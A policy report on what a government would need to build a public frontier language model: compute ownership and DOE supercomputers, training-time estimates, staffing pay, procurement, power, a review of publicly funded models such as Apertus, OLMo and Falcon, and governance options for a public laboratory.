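A government that agreed to spend a few billion dollars a year on a model would still need computers to train it on and people who know how to train it. The Department of Energy's supercomputers are the obvious choice, but many other teams already use them. Most people with recent experience of very large training runs work for companies.

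### The public share of AI computing

As late as June 2023, the most powerful AI supercomputer on public record was Frontier, a government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks ownership using a dataset of 500 machines, compiled from news, company announcements and the Top500, a ranking that supercomputer owners enter voluntarily. The dataset includes machines that had chips suited to AI and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the total performance in 2019 and about 15% in March 2025, when companies owned about 80% and joint projects made up the rest.

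The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so one large addition could shift the shares noticeably. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the true public share is probably lower than the share in the dataset.

The public share fell mainly because companies spent more. xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware, while the most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's performance. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, finds that the total capacity of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year and that of private machines 2.7-fold. Extrapolating those rates gives a public share of roughly 8% by December 2026.

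A government could rent chips instead of buying them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and part of the second. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual price. A public laboratory with enough money could seek a similar deal, but the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. The five best-supplied AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there are other owners to rent from, but OpenAI and Anthropic are buying up capacity faster than the world is adding it.

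### The Energy Department's machines

The department is adding several AI machines of its own, most of them for the Genesis Mission.

| Machine | AI chips | Timing | Who provides it | Who else will use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000, from AMD | Announced October 2025; entered the Top500 in November 2026 | AMD and the department invest jointly; Oak Ridge operates it | Genesis projects get half the time; AMD and paying partners get the other half |
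| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced October 2025 | A partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Department researchers |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced October 2025 | A partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Department researchers |
| Doudna, Berkeley | No count in the department's timeline | Due in 2026 when announced | Dell, under a contract with the department | Thousands of scientists in many fields |

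The chip counts for Equinox and Solstice come from Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. NNSA (2026) announced that two more machines, Mission and Vision, will go to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

Solstice is the only one of the four known to be anywhere near the size of a leading company's cluster. Its chips would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But the money for a machine of this size may have to come from investors. In July 2026, Argonne asked for partners to help build a centre with 100,000 chips, the number it had announced for Solstice. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private finance within 18 months, according to Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*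 (2026). Nvidia had agreed to supply chips. Argonne also wants to hear from organisations that might reserve capacity, and is asking how to govern the centre and divide its computing time, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026).

Investors who put in $6 billion will expect a lot of computing time in return, or the income from selling it. AMD already gets a share of Lux on these terms. This saves public money at the start, but a public laboratory might have to bid for time on a machine on public land.

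### How long a training run would take

The formula from the previous section, with 30% utilisation, gives the time each machine would need for a run of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's dataset implies that a Blackwell chip of the kind companies are installing can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If Solstice's chips match that, Solstice would do 7.5 × 10^19 useful operations a second and finish the run in about 15 days. At 15% utilisation, it would take about a month.

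Experiments take much longer than the final run. The table assumes, as before, that the final run uses 10% to 23% of the computing that goes into a model.

| Whole machine | Final run only | Final run and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice | 15 days | 2 to 5 months |
| Equinox | 5 months | 2 to 4 years |
| Lux | 13 months | 5 to 11 years |

Lux and Equinox are too small for this job. Solstice would be big enough to produce a model of this kind every year and still leave more than half its time for science. A run three times as large, which is Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5, would occupy all of Solstice for seven to fifteen months, including experiments. So a single machine of Solstice's size might barely keep a public laboratory within a year of the leaders, if hardly anyone else used it.

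### Sharing a machine

Scientific computers are built to be shared. An annual peer-reviewed competition called INCITE has traditionally awarded about 60% of the time on the largest machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne, and the department and the laboratories allocate the rest. A winning team receives a budget of node-hours, where a node is one server with several chips. The team submits jobs to a queue, and scheduling software fits them around everyone else's. This suits a chemist who needs half the machine for a day, and it keeps expensive hardware busy.

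A long training run fits badly into such a queue. Developers can save a copy of the weights, stop, and resume later, but every wait delays the model.

Lux, a machine run by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, shows how far apart the two kinds of use are. The smallest package the facility sells to partners is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 400 nodes for 18 days or about 40 nodes for the whole period. A run of 10^26 operations would take around 4.6 million node-hours, more than the 3.5 million a year that Lux offers to all its users combined.

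For *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about public computing in several countries. They class the Energy Department's supercomputers as general-purpose facilities, which support scientific research well but risk spreading investment too thinly across different kinds of computing. They think machines designed for AI better support AI research and a domestic industry, but may strengthen monopolies unless governments also act to open up the market.

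The department could give one team most of Solstice for several months. France did something similar on a small scale when it let the developers of BLOOM use 384 chips on its Jean Zay supercomputer for almost four months. But the laboratories, universities and companies behind the 297 Genesis projects would complain if their work had to wait while one team trained a chatbot. A public laboratory would do better with a machine reserved for it from the start, because officials would not have to take computing time away from other users.

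### What each employer can pay

Engineers who can run a large training job are scarcer than chips, and the law limits what much of the government can offer them.

| Employer | Pay in 2026, unless stated | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal agency | Up to $197,200 on the main civil service scale | Permanent jobs; rarely open to noncitizens |
| DARPA, under its special hiring law | Up to about $228,000 in basic pay for most experts, and about $380,000 for five posts | Terms of a few years; no ordinary hiring competition |
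| Contractor-operated national laboratory | No ceiling, but the government normally reimburses only a little over $600,000 a person | The agency can make exceptions for scarce skills |
| University | No federal ceiling | NSF normally pays no more than two months of a professor's salary a year |
| OpenAI | Stock awards averaging about $1.5 million an employee in 2025, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported | Salary comes on top |

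DARPA's special authority covers fewer than 200 people, and the agency needs them to choose and manage projects. Congress would have to extend the authority before another agency could use it to staff a laboratory.

Contractor-operated laboratories are far more promising. Oak Ridge's staff work for UT-Battelle and Argonne's for a company owned by the University of Chicago, so neither laboratory has to follow the civil service pay scale. They can also hire many foreign scientists, subject to security checks, which matters because so many researchers in the field come from abroad. Lockwood thought it would be necessary to pay engineers more than the president's $400,000 salary. A federal agency normally can't do that, but a contractor can, and the government will cover the cost.

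Salaries would be small compared with the price of computing. Three hundred engineers at $600,000 each would cost $180 million a year, slightly less than one final training run of 10^26 operations. The difficulty is more likely to be political, because each engineer would earn more than three times as much as a member of Congress, and Congress would decide every year whether to keep funding the salaries.

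Even $600,000 is well below what companies give their most sought-after staff, and a public laboratory has no shares to offer. Some people would accept less because they believe in the work or already have money. Anthropic's planned share sale might add to their number by making some of its engineers rich enough that salary no longer matters to them, but basing a staffing plan on such recruits would be unwise.

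### Who has kept their researchers

AI researchers have been moving to industry for a long time. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the academic share of large machine learning models also fell, from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

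Pay is only part of the reason researchers leave universities. Few universities can afford to rent more than a few thousand chips, so a researcher who wants to study large models has good reason to go elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, when Meta set out to catch up with its rivals in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised their group "industry-leading levels of compute". A public laboratory with its own large computing cluster would be a much more attractive employer than a university department, even at the same salary.

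OpenAI's early years are a useful case because it began as a nonprofit and had no shares to offer. It recruited very good people, partly by promising to work for everyone's benefit and publish its research, but it also paid them well. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing. Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher, earned more than $800,000 and still went back to Google the next year. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, partly because it needed more money for computing and staff.

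Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has recruited better than one might expect from the American pay table. It hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, on a pay scale far below either company's. The institute can offer early access to companies' models and a chance to influence governments. But Irving works in safety, where many researchers care a lot about working in the public interest. It is less clear whether the same appeal would attract engineers who keep 100,000 chips running. Those engineers also work at cloud companies and national laboratories, though, and the department's own staff have run machines with tens of thousands of chips.

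### Buying quickly

Federal agencies must usually hold an open competition before they buy something expensive. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency normally must stop work in the meantime. These rules protect taxpayers from favouritism, but AI chips go out of date in a few years, so a slow purchase can waste much of their useful life.

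Oak Ridge provides a rough comparison, because the department announced two supercomputers there on the same day in October 2025. Lux would use a new partnership model, and Discovery would follow the traditional one. MeriTalk reported that Lux would arrive in early 2026 and Discovery in 2028. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, described Lux as a joint investment and not a purchase, and gave July 2026 as the target for having it running. Lux was still under construction when StorageReview's *AMDs Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* appeared, and the first funded projects were due to start in October. Lux entered the Top500 in 14th place in November.

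So Lux took about a year, which is roughly twice as long as first scheduled but still fast for a government supercomputer. Discovery is a much bigger machine, so the purchasing method accounts for only part of the gap. AMD also got half of Lux's computing time in exchange, and a public laboratory that wanted the whole machine would have less to offer a partner.

DARPA and the Energy Department can also use agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from most procurement rules. Congress created them to attract companies that don't normally work for the government. An agency can freely negotiate terms for price, ownership and data, so a single agreement could buy computing quickly and reserve it for a public model.

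### Annual budgets

A public laboratory would struggle to get the lower prices that come with long computing contracts. A federal agency generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated, and it has limited power to sign multi-year contracts. If Congress misses its budget deadline, agencies usually get temporary funding at about the previous year's level, which they can't use to start new projects.

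Davies and Vipra recommend long-term targets and budgets for public computing, with freedom to change the details as technology develops. Congress took this approach in the CHIPS Act, which provided several years of subsidies at once that companies could plan around. A public laboratory with five years of funding in hand could negotiate for chips much as a company does and promise engineers that their jobs would last beyond the next budget dispute.

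### Sites and power

A machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips would need around 240 megawatts, judging by the power figures in Epoch AI's dataset. That is as much electricity as 200,000 American homes use. The Frontier supercomputer needs about 40 megawatts.

The department has an advantage here because it owns a lot of land, some of it already connected to high-capacity power lines. President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for data centres, and Argonne presented its partnership with Nvidia and Oracle as part of that effort. But a president can't order a state to approve a pipeline or a factory to deliver turbines sooner. Pilz and colleagues expect power to limit the growth of AI supercomputers more than chips or money will.

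Companies also struggle to get power for data centres. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre in New Mexico, was supposed to run on gas, but the state twice rejected the route of its pipeline, which is now delayed to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In September, Oracle formally notified the developer that energy delays were beyond its control (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). A public laboratory that rented space in a finished data centre would avoid most of these problems.

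### When the government has moved fast

The Manhattan Project moved quickly partly because Congress had suspended many of the usual rules. A law passed days after Pearl Harbor let the government sign contracts without competitive bidding and pay in advance. The government also took land for the project by compulsory purchase, including the Oak Ridge site, and had first claim on scarce materials.

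Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme, is a more recent example. It began in May 2020, and Americans were getting vaccinated by December. Officials used other transaction agreements to sign large contracts quickly. They also used the Defense Production Act, which let the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. Regulators authorised the vaccines under emergency rules. Years of earlier research and billions of dollars that Congress had already provided also helped.

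A government could try to use the same law to move to the front of the queue for AI chips. It would have to argue that a public model served national defence, and that argument is easier to make for a classified safety laboratory than for a public assistant. It would also be taking the chips from another customer, probably an American AI company. Congress has to renew the law periodically. Almost everyone recognised the emergency behind each of the earlier programmes, but there is no similar consensus behind a public model.

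### What money can fix, and what needs a law

A public laboratory could get most of the chips it needs with money alone, because owners will rent to anyone who pays enough. It could also hire good engineers if a contractor operated it, because the department could then approve salaries above the usual limit. Officials could decide to reserve a machine for one project, or to buy computing through an "other transaction" agreement, without a new law.

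Congress would have to act before the laboratory could hire engineers as federal employees on competitive pay or sign long contracts for chips, and before NSF or DARPA could run a service for the general public. Guaranteed funding for several years would probably help the most, since it would make both chips and people easier to get. New power stations and transmission lines would take years even with a generous budget and congressional support, which is a good reason for the first public model to use rented chips in a data centre that already has electricity.

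## What publicly funded models have achieved

Governments and universities have trained dozens of language models with public money. None has reached the frontier, and only one, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, has probably come within a year of it. Most cost very little by the standards of private frontier labs, so they are better evidence of what a few million dollars of computing can buy than of what a billion could.

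A simple way to estimate a model's lag is to find when a private company first published a similar score on the same test. This estimate is rough, because developers run tests under different settings and a model can be a year behind in one skill and three years behind in another. Two tests that come up often below are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from school to professional level, and AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students.

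The first large attempt was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, trained in 2022 with a French grant of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer worth about €3 million. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations contributed. BLOOM covered 46 languages, but in a Stanford comparison later in 2022 it did worse than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. One reason was that BLOOM learned from only 366 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about two per weight. A few weeks after its training began, DeepMind published research showing that about 20 tokens per weight makes much better use of the same computing power.

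### Apertus

Switzerland has concentrated its effort on one project, Apertus, which the federal technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL develop with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, about 40% of it not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). Training the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours and 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $12 million.

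Apertus is a fully open model that companies may use freely. Its developers excluded from the training data any text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the text was collected before they opted out.

The first version of Apertus was weak for its size. The larger model scored 69.6% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size released nine months earlier, scored 87.5%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Apertus scored 30.8% and Llama 60.3%. OpenAI had reported MMLU scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, so Apertus was at least two and a half years behind OpenAI on this test. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at a Swiss company that uses Apertus, said it was around two years behind the best American models overall.

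Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. Its developers continued training the first version instead of starting again, and added support for images and audio and an optional "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) count about 2 million chip-hours of logged training, worth $4 million, out of the 9 million chip-hours that the whole project received. That is about 22% of the total, close to the 23% that Epoch AI estimated for final runs at the Chinese company MiniMax.

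Apertus 1.5 is clearly better than its predecessor, but it trails older and smaller models in Xu and colleagues' own tests. With thinking switched off, Llama 3.3, then 19 months old, beats the larger Apertus 1.5 on 17 of 19 tests, including one of knowledge about Switzerland. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with less than half as many weights, also beats it on 17. Apertus 1.5 scores 76.5% on MMLU, well below GPT-4's result from March 2023, but does slightly better than GPT-4 did on a common programming test. A fair guess is that it reached roughly GPT-4's level about three years later. Apertus has caught up with some older open models, but private frontier models have improved at least as fast.

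Apertus 1.5 does better at the tasks its makers care about most. The smaller version follows instructions more reliably than any other model of its class in the comparison, including Qwen's. It also came within 0.6 points of Google's Gemma 4, a model almost four times its size, when translating Swiss government texts in all twelve directions between English, German, French and Italian. The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the release statement from ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

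#### What held it back

Apertus runs on Alps, which has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). Alps provides about 94 million chip-hours a year, the amount a final run of 10^26 operations needs at 30% utilisation. The first Apertus used about 6% of that. Alps also serves Switzerland's other scientists. For about two weeks during the work on version 1.5, another project needed the whole machine, so Apertus could train only at night and on weekends. The larger model's run ended before it had trained on all the images and audio prepared for it. Swissinfo reports that people are already debating the project's share of public computing.

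Sharing Alps also disrupted data collection. The team's software visited a huge number of websites to collect images, and a few of those sites were on security blacklists. Internet providers responded by blocking an address shared by all Alps users, and the team had to stop collecting until it had built a better filter.

The restrictions on data probably reduce performance, but it is hard to say by how much. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that being truly open rules out some data and that this affects performance. However, in a related study, Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without data from websites that had opted out, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. The loss was greater in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where publishers often block crawlers.

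Post-training made a larger measurable difference. The first Apertus had no reinforcement learning. In version 1.5, reinforcement learning and a further stage that trained the model on preferred answers raised the larger model's average over 37 tests from 52.2% to 61.2%, without any more pretraining. However, none of the training examples for conversation show the model both thinking and using a tool, and the released models can't do both together. The best private models now combine the two to do long programming jobs, so Apertus lacks one of the most valuable abilities of current models.

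Keeping an experienced team may also be difficult. The first technical report lists a core team of 17, only six of whom are in the core team of 23 listed for version 1.5. A few others still contributed, and the three leaders stayed. Some turnover is normal at a university, where students graduate, but training a large model depends heavily on people who have done it before.

### OLMo and the NSF–Nvidia project

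The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has done more with less computing. It released OLMo 3 in November 2025 and an improved version, OLMo 3.1, in December, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. The largest model has 32 billion weights, and all the models are fully open. Ai2 took the largest OLMo 3 from pretraining to a finished reasoning model in 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

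OLMo used less than a quarter of the chip-hours of the first Apertus and has less than half the weights, yet it is much better at reasoning. When Xu and colleagues tested both with thinking on, OLMo 3.1 scored 78.8% on the 2025 AIME and the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 21.7%. Before post-training, OLMo already averaged 67.5% on reasoning, mathematics and programming, compared with 58.3% for Apertus. Apertus led by 52.3% to 46.4% on multilingual tests. Computing power can't explain these results. Ai2 concentrated on English, mathematics and code and did far more reinforcement learning, while the Swiss developers of Apertus spread their training over as many languages as possible.

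OLMo's lag varies a great deal by skill. OLMo 3.1 scored 80.0% on the 2024 AIME, between the 74% that OpenAI's o1 scored in September 2024 and the 87% that o3-mini scored in January 2025, so it was about a year behind in contest mathematics. But its 82.7% on MMLU was below what GPT-4 had achieved more than two and a half years earlier. This is probably because a computer can check the answers to mathematics problems, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning on a small budget. Broad knowledge depends more on the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data, both of which are expensive to increase.

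Public money had little to do with this success. OLMo became a public project only in August 2025, when NSF promised $75 million and Nvidia another $77 million for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), which Ai2 leads. OMAI's new computers began operating in May 2026, half a year after OLMo 3 came out, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Ai2 chose a private cloud company, Cirrascale, to manage the hardware.

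The project has produced useful research since the award. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists MolmoPoint, a better way for a model to point at things in an image, from March 2026. In October, Ai2 released software for training models with up to trillions of weights, which it is using for the next generation of OLMo (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*). At the end of November, it released tiny language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says researchers can use them to study how models learn without needing much computing power.

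The $152 million is the largest sum NSF has helped commit to a family of open models, but it is less than the estimated $190 million for a single final training run of 10^26 operations. It also has to pay for researchers and several kinds of model. OMAI should give American scientists good models whose inner workings they can study, but it would need several times as much money to produce a model near the frontier.

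### Heavier spending in Abu Dhabi and South Korea

Abu Dhabi's government came closest to the frontier. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon and about 7 million chip-hours. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, judged that it usually fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had released those models ten and six months earlier, so Falcon was between six and ten months behind.

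Falcon, which came close to the frontier in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The first Apertus, in 2025, took almost twice as many but ended up much further behind the frontier, because companies were by then training with far more computing power and had learned to get much better results from the same amount.

Abu Dhabi also funds the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which makes the fully open K2 models. K2-V2, with 70 billion weights, came out in December 2025 and scored 88.1% on MMLU in Xu and colleagues' tests, about the same as Llama 3.3, which came out a year earlier. It scored only 31.1% on an instruction-following test where Llama scored 90.2%, though it was tested with its thinking switched off, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Its successor, K2 Think V2, scored 84.6% on the 2024 AIME, a little better than OLMo 3.1. A university funded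 by a rich government can evidently match a good private open-weight model after about a year, at least in knowledge and mathematics.

South Korea funds companies and makes them compete. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build Korean models from scratch. The government pledged about 530 billion won (about $390 million) in chips, data and other support. It wanted models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's best, and it planned to drop the weaker teams in regular reviews, a method similar to DARPA's.

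The ministry dropped two of the five teams in January 2026. Naver lost its place because its model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the rule that teams must develop their models independently. NC AI scored too low. The ministry later added a start-up, Motif Technologies. The rule against borrowing makes sense if the aim is independence from foreign suppliers, but it forbids one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

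LG's model, K-EXAONE, scored highest in the review. It has 236 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. That month the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 32 points on its index and ranked it seventh among the world's open-weight models. The best private models scored around 50, so K-EXAONE was far short of the ministry's 95% target. It was still a strong result for a programme less than six months old, but LG had been building language models with its own money for years, so the Korean models cost more than the $390 million.

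### Is fragmentation the main cause?

Europe's many small projects each had too little computing power to train a frontier model, as Tan and colleagues point out. But this explains Europe's lag only if pooling that computing power would have been enough to train one.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that pretraining Lucie, a French model with 7 billion weights, took 574,564 H100 chip-hours over about three months. Twenty projects of that size would use 11.5 million chip-hours, about an eighth of what a final run of 10^26 operations needs. Pooling those hours would have produced one model with about twice the computing used to train the first Apertus, and would have left none for experiments.

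OpenEuroLLM is a current European effort to build publicly funded language models. It involves 20 institutions and has a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. It also has more than 10 million chip-hours on four large public supercomputers in Italy, Finland, Germany and Spain. That time would be worth about $20 million at $2 an hour. It could provide about 10^25 operations if every chip were as fast as an H100, but many are older and slower.

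The OpenEuroLLM consortium has so far released many small reference models, whose quality Tan and colleagues call "unremarkable" beside families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Jenia Jitsev, one of those colleagues, receives funding through the project, so the criticism comes partly from within it. The consortium's larger computing allocation is recent, and it would be unfair to judge the project by models trained without it. Even so, with 10^25 operations, it will not match companies that have far more for experiments alone.

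Other evidence also counts against fragmentation as the main cause. Switzerland put its effort into one model and still fell at least two years behind. Ai2 used much less computing power than the Swiss and did better at reasoning, which suggests that choices about data and post-training matter a lot at this scale.

Public supercomputers are also used mostly for research other than language models. Lucie used roughly 5% of a year's time on the newest part of Jean Zay, and Apertus used a similar share of Alps. A government could give a language model ten times as much computing time without buying more chips, but this would delay other research, such as climate science and physics.

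Fragmentation has probably done more harm to staffing. Every national project needs people who can clean data, keep thousands of chips running and carry out post-training, and few people in Europe have done these things at scale. A single team could do the work once and learn from its mistakes, but spreading that team over 20 institutions would lose some of the benefit, so a consortium is only a partial remedy. Total computing power and post-training look like bigger problems than fragmentation, and pooling small projects would only partly solve them.

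### Where public computing did match private laboratories

LAION, the German nonprofit whose models Tan and colleagues consider a success, worked on models that match images with captions. OpenAI released one such model, CLIP, in 2021. CLIP learned from millions of captioned images to identify which caption belonged to which image, and could then label images in categories it had not been trained on. OpenAI published the method and the weights of several versions but did not release the training data.

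LAION collected its own captioned images from the web, eventually more than five billion, and trained open versions of OpenAI's CLIP model on public supercomputers such as JUWELS Booster in Germany. In 2022 one of these versions correctly labelled 75.3% of the pictures in a standard test, nearly matching the 75.5% scored by OpenAI's model of the same design. Larger LAION versions later did better. Tan and colleagues say that LAION's models equalled or beat similar ones from closed laboratories when they were released, which is fair, although the OpenAI design they reproduced was already more than a year old.

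This was a much easier target than a frontier language model. An early large version took about 50,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what the first Apertus needed. OpenAI had already worked out the method, so LAION could skip most of the experiments. LAION still needed data, which volunteers could gather from public web pages. The model also didn't need the long post-training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, because other developers used it as a component of their own systems, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

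LAION had too few staff to check data on this scale carefully. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that its largest data set contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the data set and released a cleaned version the following year. A government laboratory would have faced far more pressure over such a mistake, and would probably have had to pay for careful checking from the start.

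Public projects have a good chance of matching companies when the model is small, the method is known and the main obstacle is something companies don't share. Many scientific models fit this description. Translation models for languages with few speakers do too, which helps explain why Apertus does well at translating those languages.

### How close, and at what price

The table shows the cost of training the main language models, calculated at $2 per chip-hour, except for BLOOM, where it shows the value of the grant. It leaves out most experiments and salaries.

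| Model | Who paid | Price of training | Rough lag behind the best private models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | France | €3 million | More than 2 years |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Abu Dhabi | $14 million | 6 to 10 months |
| Apertus 1.0, September 2025 | Switzerland | $12 million | 2 to 3 years |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1, late 2025 | Mostly private donors | About $3 million | 1 year in contest mathematics, over 2.5 years in broad knowledge |
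| Apertus 1.5, July 2026 | Switzerland | $4 million on top of version 1.0 | About 3 years |

None of the projects in the table spent close to the $0.5 billion to $3.3 billion estimated earlier for a model some months behind the leaders, so their results can't show that a public laboratory with such a budget would fail. Together they show that about $10 million of computing is no longer enough to train a model near the frontier. In a single year, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose open-weight models are much stronger than Apertus, each spent more than ten times as much on research computing as it cost to train the first Apertus.

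Giving Apertus the same money would not guarantee the same result, because those companies also have experienced teams and fewer restrictions on their data. A good way for a public laboratory to narrow the gap cheaply would be to copy Ai2 and put much more of its effort into post-training. It could also start from another developer's open weights, as Arcee and the US Department of Energy are in effect doing with Genesis-Science-1.

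## Who would control a public model

Post-training may be the cheapest way for a public laboratory to catch up, and it is also when developers teach a model what to refuse and how to discuss politics. A legislature can fund a laboratory and still leave these and other important choices to the laboratory's engineers, a contractor or the president.

Somebody would have to answer at least six questions about a public model:

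- What data does it learn from, and do they include copyrighted works or personal records?
- What does it refuse to do, and whose values does it follow when people disagree?
- Who may use it, at what price, and who has to wait when computing power runs short?
- Does the laboratory release the weights?
- May the armed forces, intelligence agencies and police use it, and for what?
- Who can withdraw the model or close the laboratory?

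In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) proposed a federal agency, modelled on the one that runs Medicare, to make most of these decisions. It would be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion a year. They admitted the agency would begin among "shifting political winds" and said a country can't uproot an essential technology every four to eight years, but they offered no mechanism to prevent that.

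The public would find military use the hardest of these matters to follow. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, warns that defence and intelligence systems are the most likely to do permanent damage, yet the public will probably see fewer records of them than of any other systems.

### Who appoints, who pays and who can overrule

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned electricity company in the American South. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) was a private nonprofit that Congress set up in 1967 to pass federal money to public television and radio stations.

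| Institution | Who picks the head | Who sets the budget | Who can overrule it | What the public can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, such as NSF | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, each year | The president, or Congress by passing a law | Records, under the Freedom of Information Act |
| Contractor-operated national laboratory | The contractor, with the department's approval | The department, out of money from Congress | The department, through the contract | The department's records and some of the contractor's |
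| TVA | A board of nine, whom the president names and the Senate confirms | The board, out of customers' bills | The president, by replacing directors | Records and board meetings |
| CPB, until 2026 | A board whose members the president named and the Senate confirmed | Congress, two years ahead | Congress, by withdrawing the money | Accounts and board meetings |
| University consortium, such as the one behind Apertus | The universities | The universities and their funders | University leaders, and funders when grants end | Weights, data and code, if the consortium publishes them |
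| CERN | A council of member states | The council | The council, by vote | Scientific results, which its treaty requires it to publish |

President Trump changed the course of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) even though it doesn't depend on Congress for money. TVA funds itself from about $12 billion a year in revenue, according to S&P Global. Trump fired three directors in the spring of 2025, according to RTO Insider's *Trump Nominates Four to TVA Board of Directors*, which left the board with too few members to make decisions. Camacho (2025), in *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions*, called the first two dismissals "perfectly legal". The Senate confirmed four of the president's nominees in December. Two months later, Utility Dive reported, the new board voted unanimously to keep open two coal plants that an earlier board had decided to close.

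TVA's finance chief credited the president for the reversal but also pointed to fast-growing demand for electricity, so a different board might have kept the plants too. The president's influence is clearer in a case from Trump's first term, when he fired two directors after TVA decided to outsource jobs. TVA then reversed the decision, according to WPLN News. A president who disliked a public model's answers could put the same pressure on a board like TVA's.

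CERN is much harder for one government to control. Each member state has one vote on the council, which chooses the director-general. The founding treaty bars military work and requires publication, so founding a "CERN for AI" on the same terms would settle two of the six questions from the start. But few voters could name their country's delegates, and member governments' politics influence CERN's decisions. In 2024, for example, it ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine.

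### One disputed question in two institutions

If a user asks whether systemic racism is a main cause of the wealth gap between Black and white Americans, a model can argue for one view, set out several, or decline to answer. Its developers have to choose which response to reward in post-training.

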